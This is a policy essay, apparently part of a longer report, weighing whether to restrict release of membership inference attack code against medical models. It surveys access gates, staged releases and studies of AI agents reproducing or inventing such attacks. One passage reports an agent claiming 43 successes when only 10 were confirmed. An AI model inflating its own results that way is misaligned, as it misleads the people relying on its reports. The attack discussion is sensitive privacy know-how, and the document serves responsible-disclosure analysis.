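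An academic-use licence is not open source in the usual sense. *The Open Source Definition*, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, rules out licences that discriminate against any person or group (criterion 5) or any field of endeavour (criterion 6). Limiting use to academics breaks criterion 5, and limiting it to research breaks criterion 6. A narrower condition, such as a ban on testing medical models without the owner's consent, would also break criterion 6.

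In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)*, the organisation explains that it doesn't allow a licence to exclude anyone because it wants the widest possible range of people to be able to contribute. Even where export law restricts a program, the licence may remind users of the law but may not include the restriction itself.

Academic-use restrictions can make an attack script harder for small companies to find. They would be most likely to find it in the library of privacy tests from France's PANAME project, which plans to publish all or part of the library as open source. The project couldn't include a research-only script in the open part unless the script's authors gave separate permission.

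Authors who release code on request learn who wants it and can ask questions or refuse, but after sharing it they have to trust the recipient. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how a University of Washington team released Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. The team published the code for building it, but researchers had to email for the larger trained versions for several months before the team released those to everyone. This arrangement depends on somebody answering the emails, since an unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal.

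Proof of credentials is the strongest of these checks. PhysioNet, which distributes hospital records such as MIMIC-III, requires applicants to complete training in research ethics and health privacy and to sign an agreement. Students and postdocs must also name a supervisor as a reference, according to Georgia Tech's participant guide for a hackathon that used the data (*April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*). Approval may take several business days, and PhysioNet (April 2022) warned of delays of up to 45 days.

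Researchers releasing an attack could copy this without building much. One dataset on Hugging Face lets visitors see the list of files, but visitors can't open the files until they share their contact details and a link to proof that they completed the same training. A similar page could control access to attack scripts.

Requiring people to apply for access in this way identifies them and gives them something to lose if they misuse the code. But it can't control what they do once approved, and a training certificate proves only that they know the rules.

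Under version 1.5.0 of PhysioNet's agreement, users who openly publish their results promise to put the code in a repository "open to the research community". A team that builds an attack on PhysioNet's restricted records and publishes the results may therefore have no right to keep the code entirely to itself, though a repository that admits any verified researcher would arguably satisfy the promise.

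Delayed release, by contrast, blocks everyone, but only temporarily. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which they believed made partial publication futile. Their work showed that capable outsiders could rebuild the model, but two machine-learning students are not typical of the people who might want to misuse it.

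### Who gets shut out

These are the likely effects of two kinds of restriction on people who might want a membership attack:

| Would-be user | Research-only licence | Gate like PhysioNet's |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital testing its own model before release | Probably barred | Probably barred, unless the test counts as research |
| Independent auditor hired by a company | Barred | Probably barred |
| Journalist checking a developer's claims | Unclear | Unlikely to qualify |
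| Patient asking whether a model trained on their notes | Barred | Unlikely to qualify |
| Academic with a grudge against a colleague | Allowed to have the code, but not to use it this way | Can qualify |
| Thief with stolen records | Can ignore it | Must rebuild the code or get a leaked copy |

Academic-use restrictions select people by affiliation, which is a poor guide to their intentions. They have some use, because an academic who abuses the code risks a career, unlike a thief. But a patient's former colleague who now works in a hospital research department could easily get access, while the patient probably couldn't.

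PhysioNet's access rules are sensible for patients' records but would be a poor fit for attack code. People outside MIT, which hosts the data, can take the required training, as PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* explain. But PhysioNet's agreement allows access only for scientific research, and in 2022 PhysioNet advised applicants to make an institutional or educational email address their main one. Every user also needs separate approval and may not share data within a team or class, according to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* Applied to a script that contains no records, these rules would make a five-person audit team file five applications to test its own client's model.

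Restrictions also make it harder for honest researchers to reproduce published work. *ClaroAI-Bench*, which tests how well AI agents reproduce biomedical papers, found that papers with accessible data and code got reproduction scores 2.9 times higher than restricted papers. Some of that gap may exist because people who share their files also describe their methods more carefully.

It is hard to measure how often people break research-only terms or run membership attacks, because both happen on private computers.

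### What an attacker still needs after getting the code

Publishing a paper but withholding its scripts can slow attackers only if they can't easily rebuild the attack from the paper. The paper is enough, or nearly enough, to rebuild the loss attack and PREMIA, the attack on preference training. Leaky, the attack on on-policy distillation, is harder to rebuild, but its scripts would save an attacker only the programming. The attacker would still have to pay to train the reference models.

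Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025) list in *AttackPilot* what remains hard for a non-expert who already has working code, candidate datasets and candidate models. The attacker must choose a dataset whose labels match the target's task, a model that is capable but still resembles the target, and the training settings. A small training set makes an imitation model overfit, which gives clearer signals of membership, but if the set is too small, the imitation stops behaving like the target. With several options for each choice, a beginner soon faces too many combinations to judge.

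They then built an AI agent, a language model that plans and runs commands by itself, to make these choices. They tested it on 20 image classifiers that they had trained and put behind a web interface. Using GPT-4o, the agent completed every assigned attack in five runs per classifier. Its membership inference accuracy was on average 1.0% lower than that of a human expert using a standard toolkit. A run took about 27 steps and cost $0.627 in model fees.

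This is good evidence that published scripts help unskilled people, because the agent started with scripts and performed almost as well as an expert. But few real attackers would have data as good as the agent's, because Wu and colleagues gave it the other halves of the datasets used to train the target models. The agent also needed detailed guidance. A general-purpose research agent with the same scripts and data completed only 26.3% of its tasks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would presumably need less help.

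### Can AI agents rebuild an attack from the paper?

Withholding the scripts achieves little if an agent can write them from the paper's text. The closest evidence on whether agents can do this comes from tests in which they reproduce other kinds of research.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper they fixed one result in advance, and an agent succeeded only if it reached that number, within a tolerance, from an experiment it had run itself. They sorted the papers by what their authors had released:

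| Released with the paper | Strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best rate by any agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 14 of 34 papers (41%) | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 9 of 33 (27%) | 27% |
| Data, no code | 4 of 33 (12%) | 15% |

The agents did worst where they had no code, which supports the case for withholding it. But each row contains different papers, and each agent tried each paper only once. With only 33 papers per row, the drop from 27% to 12% could be due to chance. Papers without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons.

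A run cost $12.21 on average, and a confirmed success cost $66, most of it for computing. If runs without code cost about the same as the others, a 15% success rate means roughly $80 per reproduction. Some attacks would fail to reproduce in every attempt, so $80 would not guarantee a particular one. But that cost alone would not deter many attackers.

These rates probably understate what the best current agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The failures also look fixable. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was to code the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

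Requiring agents to check their work may help a great deal. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, the agent had to record evidence for each claim before it could finish. In 12 runs over four scientific machine-learning papers, it matched all 158 targets it had recorded. The sample of papers was very small, though, and repeated runs differed in numerical accuracy and in how they divided a paper into targets.

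Training also helps agents replicate research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents 60 minutes and a seventh of one graphics processor to rebuild a missing figure from a paper. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on such tasks and let it use GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. It did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks from scientific papers unlike those in its training. The scores compare agents with each other, so they don't show how many figures a reader would accept as full replications.

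Newer models still can't reproduce experiments routinely. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested ten agents, using models that included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The best agent fully reproduced 13 of 93 experiments (14%), and the highest average score for partial progress was 59%. The experiments were mainly from fields such as antenna design, photonics and chemistry, and the agents had to operate specialist simulators. A membership attack needs only ordinary machine-learning software, so agents would probably succeed more than 14% of the time.

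The older results from *PaperBench*, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, are now a poor guide to what agents can do. The best agent in early 2025 scored 21%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). On a subset of the papers, the best agent scored 27% and the human comparison group 41%, so even skilled people fail to replicate much of a paper when they have to start from its text.

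People using coding agents still often fail to reproduce papers' results. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, describes a 19-day event in 2026 at which 1,221 participants used coding agents to try to reproduce papers from a large machine-learning conference. Automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers, but all the claims in only 266 (12%). *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which tested agents on social-science papers, found that GPT-5.4 did better in one agent framework (the software around the model) than in another, and that every agent struggled to reproduce whole tables.

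An attacker has an easier task than these agents in one way, because the tests reward an agent for matching the paper's reported result, while an attacker may be satisfied with a version of Leaky that identifies half as many patients as the original.

The attacker's task is harder in another way, because a broken membership test still produces a score for every record. One agent in the *RECLAIM* tests, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 successes, but the auditing model confirmed 10 of its runs. An attacker using that agent could easily end up with a meaningless list of patients. A careful attacker would first test the code on a small model trained on known records, but someone acting on a passing grudge might not, and could then accuse the wrong person.

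### Agents that invent new attacks

Agents can also design membership attacks without a paper to copy. In *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)*, Tran, Kotevska and Xiong (2026) built a system in which some agents propose ways to score a record and others write the code, run it and analyse the result. The system stores every attempt, and later designs build on earlier ones. Each search was limited to 100 designs and two hours.

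The system's clearest gains came on pre-trained models that return only text. In detecting scientific papers from the training data of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, its best design reached an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.547 for an existing attack by human researchers. At a 1% false positive rate, though, the share of training papers caught rose only from 6% to 8%. The gain was more useful on models that show their reasoning, where the share of training texts caught at that rate rose from 7.7% to 12.9% for scientific papers and from 8.2% to 18.5% for books.

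Tran and colleagues also ran a search that did not start from a human-made attack. It improved more slowly at first but finished within 0.01 AUROC of the search that did. So for this type of attack, an author might gain little time by keeping even the idea secret. The agents ran on Qwen-3-80B, an open model, and in one comparison Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, found a stronger attack.

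Some of the results deserve less weight. In the tests on models that take images as input, a classifier that didn't use the target model separated members from non-members with an AUROC of 0.944 on one dataset, while the system's best attack reached 0.770. The two groups evidently looked different to begin with, so the agents may have learned to detect that difference.

*AutoMIA* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate system of the same name for attacking models that read images. The system uses the models' output probabilities, and it usually matched or beat attacks designed by people. In one test its AUROC was 0.778, compared with 0.616 for the best older method. In another, the scores were 0.994 and 0.993.

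Both systems need records already known to be members or non-members, which an outsider often lacks. The agents improve a design by checking how well it separates the two groups. A hospital has such records for its own model. A thief would need to train an imitation model, or find a similar model with published training data, and hope that the attack also worked on the hospital's model. In one test by Tran and colleagues, an attack designed on scientific papers worked well on text from PubMed, a biomedical source, but poorly on computer code.

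Tran and colleagues' agents also designed only the last step of the attack, scoring the target's responses. People had already decided what to ask the target. Most of Leaky's advantage comes from the earlier steps, where the attacker samples fresh answers and trains suitable reference models. These experiments therefore don't show that the system would have discovered Leaky.

Tran and colleagues have published the code for their system, which they warn could help people find stronger attacks on models already in use. Withholding the script for one simple attack will therefore have less effect than it would have had a few years ago. Scripts for a complicated attack may still help an attacker.

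### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Their main questions about attackers are whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. They ask the same about defenders, as well as how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it would be to distribute.

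Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They therefore reject the common argument that another team will soon publish the same thing, because if everyone reasoned that way, nobody would ever hold anything back. They do take into account whether attackers could rebuild the method themselves.

The people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Within this zone, the idea is most useful to experts who nearly found it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and trained models help people who can't afford the computing. In Leaky's case, the scripts help a weak programmer, while the reference models help a good programmer with no budget.

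AI agents change who needs the released code to run an attack. Someone who once needed the scripts may now be able to reproduce the attack from the paper with an agent's help, which reduces the benefit of withholding them. But someone who could not have used the scripts at all may now be able to give them to an agent like AttackPilot, which increases that benefit. As long as agents do much better with code than without it, the second effect could easily be larger.

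Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They don't weigh the other benefits of open science, and their main examples involve AI that imitates people, such as a cloned voice that fools an employee into sending money. Nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice, whereas developers can defend a trained model against membership inference with differential privacy, though this can undo most of what the training achieved.

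Another of their examples is closer to this case. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. Someone planning a new building could easily use that warning, but the owner of an old one would have to pay a lot to replace the locks. Attacks on trained models divide developers in the same way, except that a developer can't fix copies of a model that others have already downloaded.

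### Why published exploits are a poor comparison

People who want researchers to release working code often point to software security. Lent and colleagues, for example, cite Rapid7's figures on how quickly criminals exploit new flaws. If attackers need so little time, withholding demonstration code mainly hurts defenders.

Those figures cover only flaws that attackers later exploited widely. They don't measure how often a published exploit leads to an attack, or how many attacks would have happened without one. The study of patched flaws that Koch and colleagues cite suggests the opposite. A patch can show an attacker where the flaw was, so even helpful publication can lead to earlier attacks.

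Neither finding applies easily to trained models. A criminal can run one software exploit against every unpatched machine on the internet and sell the access, but a membership inference attacker needs a suitable record and model for each victim and may earn nothing from a match. So there is less reason to expect a rush of attacks on the day the code is released.

Delaying the release of attack code also protects models less than it protects software, because developers can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. An attacker can wait for the code and use it on those copies.

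### The best case for restricting code

A restriction that stops only a few attacks could still prevent permanent harm, because a patient can't make an employer forget, for example, that they have HIV. The people the restriction inconveniences may lose only a few weeks. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a determined expert can get around it, because most people with a reason to look up a particular patient are not experts and may give up.

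The argument for restricting attack code is strongest when the attack is hard to rebuild and works on already-downloaded models trained on sensitive data. Publishing the code can't help anyone fix those copies, and it gives new abilities to whoever has them. The argument is weakest for the loss attack or PREMIA, which an agent or a student could write in an afternoon.

Delaying an attack has some value, since by the time it happens a patient may have changed jobs or told their family about the diagnosis. But an attack a year later still exposes the diagnosis, so the larger benefit has to come from people whom the restriction deters from ever trying. We can only guess how many there are. The benefit also shrinks as AI agents improve and can recreate withheld attack code sooner. Anthropic gave faster rediscovery as a reason for shortening its own disclosure deadlines, and the same reasoning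 applies here.

Restricting the code can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose a hospital can't get the code, tests its model with only the loss attack, and publishes a model that leaks. Its patients lose their privacy as permanently as the people the restriction protected would have. One such mistake could expose hundreds of people, and every later download of the model would add to the number of possible attackers. The case for restriction is therefore much stronger if hospitals can get access within days than if only academics can.
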